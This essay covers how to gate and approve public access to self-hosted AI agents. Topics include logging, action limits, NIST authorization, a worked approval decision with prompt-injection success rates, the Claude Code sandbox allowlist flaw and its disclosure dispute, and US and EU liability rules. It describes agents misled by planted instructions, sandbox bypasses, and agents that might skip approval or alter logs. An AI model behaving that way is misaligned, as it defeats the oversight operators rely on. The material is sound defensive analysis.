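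A log is of little use if a misled agent can alter or delete it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. An ordinary chat transcript may not be enough. OpenClaw stores transcripts as files on the operator's disk. Any program with access to the files can read them, and a program running under the operator's account could probably change them too.

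Limits on actions should depend on how easily someone can reverse each action. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval where a mistake would do serious harm. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent left to decide this itself can choose not to ask. For the remaining actions, an operator can base the limit on how much damage she could repair. For example, if someone reads the log twice a day and the office could apologise to at most ten clients, the agent should send no more than ten emails per half-day.

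It's safer to count as "serious" any flaw that helps an outsider reach the shell, the files or the login, not only those rated high or critical, because the chain of three OpenClaw flaws included some rated moderate. Operators also can't check for unpublished flaws that the developer may know about. A developer who receives a report of such a flaw should therefore withdraw support for the affected stage until the fix is out, even if the reason has to stay private for a while.

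None of these conditions measures how often planted text will mislead the model. Whoever decides whether to allow public access also has to set a limit for that risk.

### Who signs, on what evidence and for how long

Even if an agent meets every condition, someone has to decide whether the use is worth the remaining risk. US federal agencies do this through an authorization to operate, a formal decision that a system may run despite its known risks. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the procedure. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a short web guide, the purpose of this step is accountability.

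A senior manager called the authorizing official makes the decision. Her staff can analyse the evidence, but NIST does not let her delegate the acceptance of risk. She reads a package containing the system's security and privacy plan, the assessors' report, and a list of unfixed weaknesses with planned repairs and dates. If the assessors retest after a repair, they add the new finding and keep the original. The official weighs the agency's needs against the risk to the agency, other organisations and individuals.

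Her decision includes terms of use, an end date and any events that would trigger a review. If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, she refuses approval, and any system already running has to stop. She can also withdraw an approval if the people running the system break its terms, for example by letting the monitoring lapse. NIST lets an agency drop the end date if its monitoring is good enough, but the official must then reconsider the risk at set intervals.

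At CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer signs the authorization. The package also includes a privacy assessment, a plan for restoring service, and the record of an exercise in which staff walked through that plan. An authorization usually lasts three years, with penetration tests and other checks every year. A major change requires a new assessment and signature. CMS's examples include a software upgrade, a change to the system's network ports, and a breach in which outsiders reached sensitive data.

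NIST tells organisations that they cannot eliminate all risk, and CMS requires the same official to approve the residual risk. An authorization therefore records that a named person accepted the risk of a particular use, on stated terms and until a stated date. It neither establishes that the system is safe nor covers a new group of users.

### A version for volunteer projects

Volunteer maintainers have no authority over other people's machines and no money to cover those people's losses, so they can't accept risk on an operator's behalf. A related NIST procedure, the authorization to use, suits them better. In it, one organisation reads the evidence that another has prepared about a shared system, then accepts the risk to its own information. It checks how old the evidence is and whether its own setup differs, and it may ask for more tests or add protections. NIST's rules require a federal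 agency to have already authorised the system, so a volunteer project could divide the work this way, but without the official standing of a NIST authorization.

The maintainers could publish a scope statement, the result for each condition, and the unfixed risks. A named maintainer would then sign a statement listing the stages the release supports. Ideally, someone other than the signer would have run the tests, and a project with a single maintainer could ask an experienced user to repeat them. The operator signs a separate statement for her own installation. If she is the only user, her statement might be four lines in a text file: what the agent may do, which risks she accepts, when she will review these decisions, and how to shut the agent off.

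Three years is much too long for an approval to last when software gets security advisories as often as OpenClaw does. But requiring a new signature for every upgrade might delay an urgent fix. The operator could instead install security fixes at once, rerun the automatic checks, and make a new decision only when the model, tools or users change. I'd also have the approval expire after about 90 days, since people forget what they agreed to.

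The operator can accept a risk to her own files, but her clients have a say about theirs. NIST's official has to consider people outside the agency for the same reason. The operator can ask her clients for permission or keep their documents away from the agent.

### Conditions that projects publish now

The "Minimum safeguards" for Presenton, a self-hosted program for making presentations, include configuring a long admin password before allowing remote access, encrypting connections through a trusted proxy, and opening only the ports that the work needs. An operator could check most of these in an afternoon, but the list doesn't specify how long the password must be. Presenton also recommends a private network unless the operator requires public access. Needing public access doesn't show that the installation is ready for it.

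OpenClaw advises operators to start with the smallest access that works, "then widen it as you gain confidence". The starting point is right, but confidence is a poor test for widening access. An operator may feel confident after a month with no apparent problems only because she never looked at the logs. OpenClaw's runbook is more definite because it sets fixed requirements for public exposure.

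The OpenClaw project also describes OpenClaw as "both a product and an experiment". A company can't tell from this candid description which uses are ready and which are still experimental. Labels such as "alpha" and "production-ready" have the same weakness unless the project publishes the criteria a release must meet for each one.

Anthropic offers a range of options and lets the operator choose, reasoning that a developer with a laptop needs less protection than a company processing many customers' data. It compares four kinds of isolation by strength, speed and complexity. For example, gVisor can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. Anthropic still considers the extra isolation often worthwhile when several customers share a system or the agent handles untrusted content.

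This approach spares hobbyists from precautions meant for a hospital and helps operators work out how to meet a condition, but it is less helpful for deciding whether they have done enough. A company that must justify its decision to clients would still have to write its own conditions for allowing public access, and would probably use Anthropic's options to meet them.

### The architecture practice makes its decision

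The five people at the architecture practice already use the agent, although nobody there formally approved this. Suppose the director now wants to add a chat window to the website so that anyone can ask the same agent about the practice's work. She applies the gate first to the existing staff access, then to the public proposal. The agent, results and limits are all invented.

| Condition | Five invited staff | Anyone on the website |
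|---|---|---|
| Login fails closed | Pass: the agent wouldn't start without login settings, and all 9 bad logins failed | Pass for the control page; visitors to the chat need no login |
| Update route | Pass: the slowest recent fix took 4 days, and the limit is 7 | Fail: the limit is 2 days |
| Tested shutdown | Pass: 3 minutes, and the limit is 15 | Fail: nobody is available at night |
| No unresolved serious advisory | Pass on November 2 | Pass on November 2 |
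| Isolation on by default | Pass: 20 of 20 attempts to change outside files failed, and commands stopped when the container did | Pass |
| Secrets out of the agent's reach | Pass: the agent couldn't find the fake password | Pass |
| Restricted egress | Pass, with browsing off for mailbox tasks | Fail: the agent's replies go straight to strangers |
| Logging | Pass: the office manager traced 10 of 10 actions, and the agent couldn't edit the log | Pass |
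| Limits on cost and actions | Pass: the agent stopped at $20 a day | Fail: one visitor could use up the whole allowance |
| Separation between users | Not needed, because all five may now see everything the agent holds | Fail: version 4.2 has no separation |
| Outside testing | Not needed | Fail: the minimum is 5 days, and nobody has done any |

The staff result depends on changes the practice made first. Following its own risk list, the practice moved personnel letters to a mailbox the agent can't read and gave the accounting plug-in a read-only login.

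The director then considers planted instructions. Before looking at the test results, she decided to accept up to a 10% chance that one would cause a leak or deletion by January 15, when the entry for incoming email is due for review. She set the limit there because the folder is backed up nightly and a leaked quote would embarrass the practice but not close it. She guesses that two malicious emails will arrive by then. In the developer's tests, attackers succeeded on their first attempt in 3 of 200 tasks, which gives about a 3% chance that at least one of the two emails works. Allowing for the small number of tests raises this to about 8%, still within her limit. The developer didn't test this particular mailbox, so she treats both figures as rough.

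A visitor to the website can keep trying to attack the agent. When attackers had 50 attempts, they succeeded in 22 of the 200 tasks, or 11%. If the chat window is about as easy to attack as the tasks in the test, a single determined visitor before January 15 would be enough to exceed the limit.

Three entries on the practice's risk list decide the public result:

- **Shared transcripts (entry 5).** The practice could accept this risk among five colleagues. A stranger who could search the same transcripts would find client correspondence, and no test score can make up for the missing separation.
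- **Rivals' quotes (entry 2).** A dishonest contractor would no longer have to hide an instruction in a document. He could ask the chat window for his rivals' prices and read the answer there, without triggering the approval rule for email.
- **Planted instructions (entry 1).** Strangers get many attempts and see the agent's response to each one.

The risks from a harmful plug-in update and from the model provider would be much the same either way. The director signs this decision:

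> November 2, 2026. I accept the risks on our list, as updated today, for our five employees' use of version 4.2. Browsing stays off for mailbox tasks, personnel letters stay in their separate mailbox, and the accounting plug-in keeps its read-only login. This approval ends on January 15, 2027, or earlier if we change the model, add a tool or a user, or have a leak. I do not approve public access.

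If a client asks, the practice can truthfully answer that the director has approved the agent for staff use until January 15, with known risks. "Our assistant passed its security review" would leave out who may use the agent, when the approval ends and the 3% chance of a leak or deletion that the director accepted. The client might also point out that the joint guidance is to limit agents to non-sensitive tasks, and that contractors' quotes are arguably sensitive. The director can depart from that guidance, but she should record her reason in the decision.

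The practice could still offer a chat window by running a second installation on a separate machine that holds only published brochures and has no shell, browser or email. The agent couldn't then give the contractor his rivals' prices, because it wouldn't have them. Visitors might still see each other's questions, so the practice would have to keep past conversations where the agent can't read them. It would also need a cost limit for each visitor, outside testing and someone to shut the agent down at night.

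### Checklists, arbitrary limits and operators who ignore the gate

The gate may become a box-ticking exercise, since an operator in a hurry can tick "login" after setting the password to the name of the practice. Requiring a recorded attempt to break each protection makes this harder, especially if someone other than the person who set it up runs the check. The deeper problem remains that a list covers only what its author thought of. The gym assistant could probably have passed most of the eleven conditions, since it seems to have harmed another customer while doing a job its user had given it. This is a good reason for a person to read the risk list and make the decision, with the power to refuse access even when every box is ticked.

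The thresholds are partly arbitrary. A 10% limit accepts 9% and rejects 11%, though the two differ little in risk. A more cautious director might have chosen 2%, which would have stopped her own staff from using the agent, so the director should know that the staff decision depends on the limit she picks. The missing separation would block public access at any limit. Writing the limit down before seeing the results still helps, because an operator who has already built the chat window may be tempted to accept 12%. The operator can also change the limit later, if they do so openly and record the date and reason.

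The hardest objection to answer is that users will expose the agent anyway. The scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control pages despite the project's warning, and a longer list of conditions would probably have deterred few of those operators. Developers can build some of the pass-or-fail conditions into the software, as OpenClaw did with its login check at startup. Zheng and colleagues built an add-on skill that automates key security settings for people without technical training. The skill should help some operators who would never read a manual, but they have to know about it and install it first.

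Stricter software can also create risk, because an operator who can't reach her agent from her phone may search for a workaround and paste in a command that disables the login. The developer can reduce this risk by making the private-network stage easy to set up, with an option that creates an encrypted connection and a strong password in a minute or two. Some people will still put an unprotected agent on the internet, since they can edit open-source code. The developer can't stop them, but can avoid encouraging them by advertising public access only for releases that have passed the gate for it.

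## Correcting claims after release and answering for false ones

The director's approval ends on January 15 even if nobody reviews it. Security claims on a developer's website usually have no end date and can stay there for years while the software changes with every release.

### How a claim lapses

A claim lapses when its evidence no longer covers the version and conditions people are using, though it may still be true. If the developer of the invented agent releases version 4.3 without repeating the 60 sandbox tests, the sandbox probably still works, but nobody has checked. The developer can fix this by running new tests or narrowing the claim. If a claim was false when published, the developer also needs to issue a correction, because people may have relied on it.

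A new feature can make a claim false by adding a route that nobody considered. Suppose version 4.3 gains a calendar tool that runs outside the container. The claim that the shell tool can't read files outside the folder would still be true, but the claim that the agent can't read them would not. A changed default can also make a claim false without any new code, as when OpenClaw widened what its session tools could reach.

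A flaw in outside software that the agent relies on can undermine a security claim even when the agent and its settings stay the same. The sandbox in version 4.2 depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, so its developer also has to follow their security advisories.

An agent running on a stronger model may resist planted instructions better but do more damage when it fails. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It reported that safeguards and training had made failures less likely, but that the possible damage kept growing with capability and access. A developer who changes the model therefore has to review the consequences in the risk list as well as the attack success rate. Attackers can also use a stronger model to write better attacks, so an old attack success rate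 may be too optimistic even for an agent that hasn't changed.

Finally, evidence can disappear. When readers could no longer download OpenClaw's formal models, the results became reports that they had to take on trust.

### A register of claims

A developer can keep track of all this in a register with one row per claim. Here are three rows for version 4.2:

| Claim | Evidence | Review by | What brings the review forward | Where the claim appears |
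|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed shell commands can't change files outside the folder | 60 failed attempts on October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | A change to the container settings, or a Docker or kernel advisory | Landing page and manual |
| A caller without a login can't use the network port to run a command | Refusal tests for three entrances | Every release | A new entrance or a changed login default | Security page |
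| Attackers misled the agent in 22 of 200 tasks within 50 attempts | Test on October 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | A new default model, or a published attack that works better | Security page and setup program |

At each release, the developer reruns the automatic tests and compares the list of changes with the fourth column. If a change matches, a named person reviews the claim before the release goes out. If nobody repeats a test, the claim keeps its old version number.

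Review dates are easy to miss, so a script on the website can replace any claim that is overdue for review with "We haven't checked this since version 4.2." The developer should also keep each old wording on a dated page. An operator who still runs version 4.1 needs the claim for that version, and after an incident people will want to know what the developer had promised.

A person can't review every claim if releases come almost daily. The security researcher Aonan Guan counted about 130 versions of Claude Code in five and a half months, or more than five a week. A project at that pace has to automate the tests and save human review for the named triggers. A small project with fewer releases can keep the work manageable by publishing fewer claims.

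### An empty list that allowed everything

The sandbox runtime that can enclose all of Claude Code is also the library Claude Code uses to sandbox shell commands. An operator can list the domains that sandboxed commands may contact. According to Guan (2025), in *allowedDomains*, the runtime's documentation stated "Empty array = no network access". However, when the list was empty, sandboxed commands could connect to any server.

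The flaw therefore affected people who had chosen what looked like the strictest setting. Trying to connect once with an empty list would have revealed the mismatch.

Another developer, Ben Drucker, raised the problem publicly on November 18, 2025, and Guan independently reported it to Anthropic three days later. By Guan's timeline, Anthropic fixed the library on November 24 and released the fix to Claude Code users in version 2.0.55 on November 26. In Guan's tests, the same connection succeeded in version 2.0.54 and failed in 2.0.55.

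The official notice, GitHub's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025), followed on December 4. It credits Drucker and identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-66479, its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The advisory covers all versions of the library before 0.0.16 and explains that the network sandbox wasn't properly enforced if the policy "did not configure any allowed domains". It doesn't mention that the documentation had promised the opposite, or that Claude Code contained the library.

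GitHub rates the flaw's severity as low, and *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 1.8 out of 10. The score is based on an attacker who acts locally with high privileges and causes only a limited loss of confidentiality. Guan thought this understated the risk to people who relied on the documented isolation. He has a point, because someone who plants an instruction in a web page needs no account on the machine. But the flaw only removed a protection that would have limited the damage from such an instruction.

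### The dispute over telling Claude Code users

Guan objected mainly to what happened after the repair. The changelog for version 2.0.55 described it as "Fixed proxy DNS resolution being forced on by default". An operator reading that would have assumed a networking fault and had no reason to check her logs. When Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, Anthropic replied, "The root cause is in the library".

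In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (May 2026), Guan said that a team using the setting had "no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" and received no notice afterwards. He added that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library named in the CVE.

Anthropic's decision about the CVE is defensible because one entry for the faulty library avoids a separate entry for every product that contains it. But practice varies. Guan pointed out that React and Next.js, two web programming tools, each received a CVE when React had a critical flaw. He later told The Register that it could be reasonable either to issue a CVE or not, "but the advisory is a must" (Lyons, 2026, *Even Claude agrees*).

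Guan has the better argument about the advisory. Users needed to know that a setting had failed, whichever piece of code was to blame. Anthropic also had ways to tell them. Its changelog for Claude Code labels other fixes as security issues, including one in January 2026 for passwords and keys that could appear in debug logs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) records an April 2026 advisory for Claude Code itself, issued because its sandbox had failed to keep file changes inside the workspace.

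The press coverage in May concerned a second flaw in the same network filter, which could let commands contact sites that the user's list should have blocked. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan reported it, and told Lyons that "Anyone can view" the code change. Guan didn't dispute the timeline, but he objected that Claude Code users again got no advisory. A public code change is a poor substitute for an advisory, because an attacker may study it to find out what was broken, while an ordinary operator is unlikely to read it.

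Guan also made an absolute claim in *Anthropic Claude Code sandbox bypass allows second data exfiltration exploit*, writing that there was "never a moment when the sandbox actually worked". But by his own account, the first flaw affected people with an empty list, and the second affected people whose list included a wildcard, an entry that covers many addresses at once. Someone who had listed exact site names would apparently have been unaffected by both. Neither flaw shows that the sandbox's file restrictions failed.

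His dates changed too. In December he advised users to check their logs for November and December. He later identified 2.0.24 as the first affected version, and the sandbox had been available since October 20, so anyone who followed the first advice would have missed almost two weeks of logs. Corrections need version numbers and dates, and they may need correcting themselves.

### What a correction contains

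A good correction gives the old claim, what was false about it, the affected versions and dates, what the user should do now, and the revised claim. Using the dates and versions that Guan and GitHub give, Anthropic could have published this with version 2.0.55:

> **Security correction for Claude Code, November 26, 2025**
>
> The documentation for our sandbox runtime, which Claude Code uses, said that an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access. This was false, and sandboxed commands could connect to any server. The problem affected Claude Code versions 2.0.24 to 2.0.54 on macOS and Linux, starting on October 20, 2025. If you used an empty list, you were affected until you installed version 2.0.55. From that version, an empty list blocks network connections from sandboxed shell commands, but it doesn't restrict tools that run outside the sandbox. We recommend updating now, then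 checking your network logs for connections you don't recognise, going back to the day you first used the setting. We also recommend replacing any passwords or keys that sandboxed commands could read.

The notice repeats the old promise so that readers can recognise the claim they relied on. "We have improved network isolation" would be true, but readers couldn't tell from it that the earlier isolation had failed. The notice also states that each user's exposure ended only when they updated. November 26 is the date of the fix, but a team that updated in January was exposed until then.

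The advice about passwords makes sense even when nobody has reported a theft, because the developer can't see what happened on every user's machine. Users can decide for themselves how much they can learn from their logs. If the developer has looked for signs of attacks, it should state in the notice where it looked and what it found.

The correction belongs wherever the old claim appeared, in the changelog, and in a product advisory. The changelog entry can be one line, such as "Security: an empty domain list did not block network access. Users of this setting should read our correction." A notice inside the program would also reach people who never read changelogs.

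Candid corrections, like a published risk list, may lead some buyers to choose a rival that discloses less. But in this case Drucker had already raised the problem publicly and anyone could read the repaired code, so staying silent mostly kept the information from users.

### Deceptive claims under US law

In the United States, a false security claim can also be illegal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect her choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

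The video-meeting company Zoom advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which people in the field understand to mean that only the participants can decrypt a meeting. The FTC's 2020 complaint alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access its customers' meetings. It also alleged that Zoom used weaker encryption than the 256-bit encryption it advertised, and that it stored some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days, though it had promised to encrypt them immediately.

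Zoom acknowledged in April 2020 that it used "end-to-end encryption" differently from the accepted definition. A company's own definition is little help if customers reasonably understand the words in their usual sense. An agent developer who uses "sandboxed" or "private" in an unusual sense could face the same problem.

Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in February 2021. The order lasts 20 years. It forbids Zoom to misrepresent its privacy and security practices and requires a security programme with independent assessments every two years. It imposed no fine, though a company that breaks such an order can face civil penalties. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that the settlement offered no help to affected users.

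A software bug isn't automatically deception. The FTC's 1984 *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. If the advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, such as a laboratory test, the advertiser needs at least that much. A developer who tested a sandbox properly and missed an unusual flaw is in a much better position than one who never tested it. Keeping the claim online after learning it is false would be hard to defend, however good the original tests were.

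The Act mainly concerns business. Its definition of a corporation covers organisations run for their own or their members' profit, which leaves out many charities. The Act is unlikely to be enforced against a volunteer who gives code away. A company can't rely on the same protection just because its product is free, since the product can still be part of a business. Private individuals can't sue under the Act, but they may have other options under state consumer laws.

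### The Cyber Resilience Act

EU law requires some developers to publish risks and corrections. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since September 11, 2026, and most other duties start on December 11, 2027. The EU can amend these dates, so developers should check the current consolidated text.

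A manufacturer here means whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Annex II lists what the manufacturer has to tell users, including the product's intended purpose and security properties, how to install security updates, and when security support ends. The manufacturer must also disclose any known or foreseeable circumstances, under intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. The manufacturer of an agent that reads email could hardly leave out the risk of instructions planted in messages.

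Annex I requires secure default settings and sets rules for correcting flaws. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its impact and severity, information that identifies the affected product, and help for users in fixing it. In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. Updates must also come with messages that explain any action users should take. These rules didn't apply to Claude Code in 2025. If they had, a changelog entry about DNS would probably not have been enough, and naming only the library might not have let users identify the product.

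The duty to report to authorities is narrower. It covers vulnerabilities that someone is actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The manufacturer sends the reports to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
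| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them what steps they can take. These reporting duties also cover older products. A flaw like CVE-2025-66479 would trigger them only if there were reliable evidence that an attacker had used it.

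The Act exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Accepting donations doesn't make a project commercial if its developers aren't trying to make a profit. Charging for the software usually does, and using a free program to sell another service may. Requiring users' personal data can also make a project commercial, unless the developer needs the data only for purposes such as improving security. People who only contribute code to someone else's project aren't responsible for the product under the Act.

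The Act places "open-source software stewards" between volunteers and manufacturers. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keep the project viable. They must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities. They also have limited reporting duties, which depend on their part in the development and on whether an incident affects systems they run for that work. On a plain reading, these duties begin in December 2027, because the article on stewards isn't among the parts that apply early. Authorities can't fine stewards under the Act, but for the most serious breaches they can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

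A company that sells a product based on a free AI agent is usually the manufacturer of that product. It has to check the components it uses, including those written by volunteers, and can't pass its duties back to the volunteers.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Regulators enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts can presume some of this in certain cases. The directive explicitly covers software. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

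The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim. If a defect in a commercial agent deletes a woman's family photographs, she may have a claim for her losses. If she can restore them free of charge from a backup, she may have lost nothing that the directive compensates. The architecture practice couldn't claim for its deleted drawings, because it is a business and the drawings are professional data. A leak of private letters isn't enough by itself to support a claim under the directive, though data protection law may help.

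Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented it. A promise that a system "remains secure" could therefore raise the standard the manufacturer has to meet. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update, or by a missing security update, while the software remains under its control. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

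Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt here too. If a company builds such software into a commercial product and a defect in that software causes harm, the injured person can claim from the company but not from the volunteers who wrote it.

### What disclaimers and "experimental" labels can do

Many open-source licences state that the software comes "as is", without any warranty. Such a clause can limit contract claims, depending on national law, but it doesn't settle whether an advertisement was deceptive. The FTC's deception statement warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, so a developer can't rely on the licence to withdraw a promise of "complete isolation" made on the landing page.

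A clear statement next to a security claim can change what a reasonable reader understands the claim to mean. For example, "sandbox for shell commands only" may prevent a false impression, while "use at your own risk" doesn't identify the missing protection.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Courts consider warnings and instructions when deciding what safety people could expect, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Calling a paid product "open source" or "a hobby project" doesn't bring it within the open-source exemption, which depends on how the developer supplies it.

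The Cyber Resilience Act lets a manufacturer offer unfinished software that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, but only for the time needed for testing. A visible notice must state that the software doesn't comply and won't be available for anything other than testing. An agent that people have used for their daily work for two years would be hard to fit into this exception, even if every page called it "experimental".

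For a real test release after the main duties begin, the invented agent's developer could write:

> This is a test release of version 6.0, available until March 31, 2028. It does not comply with the EU Cyber Resilience Act, and we offer it only for testing. It can delete or leak any file you give it, so please use copies and test accounts.

By setting an end date, the developer commits to withdrawing the release or finishing the work, and testers can follow the last sentence to avoid losing anything they need.
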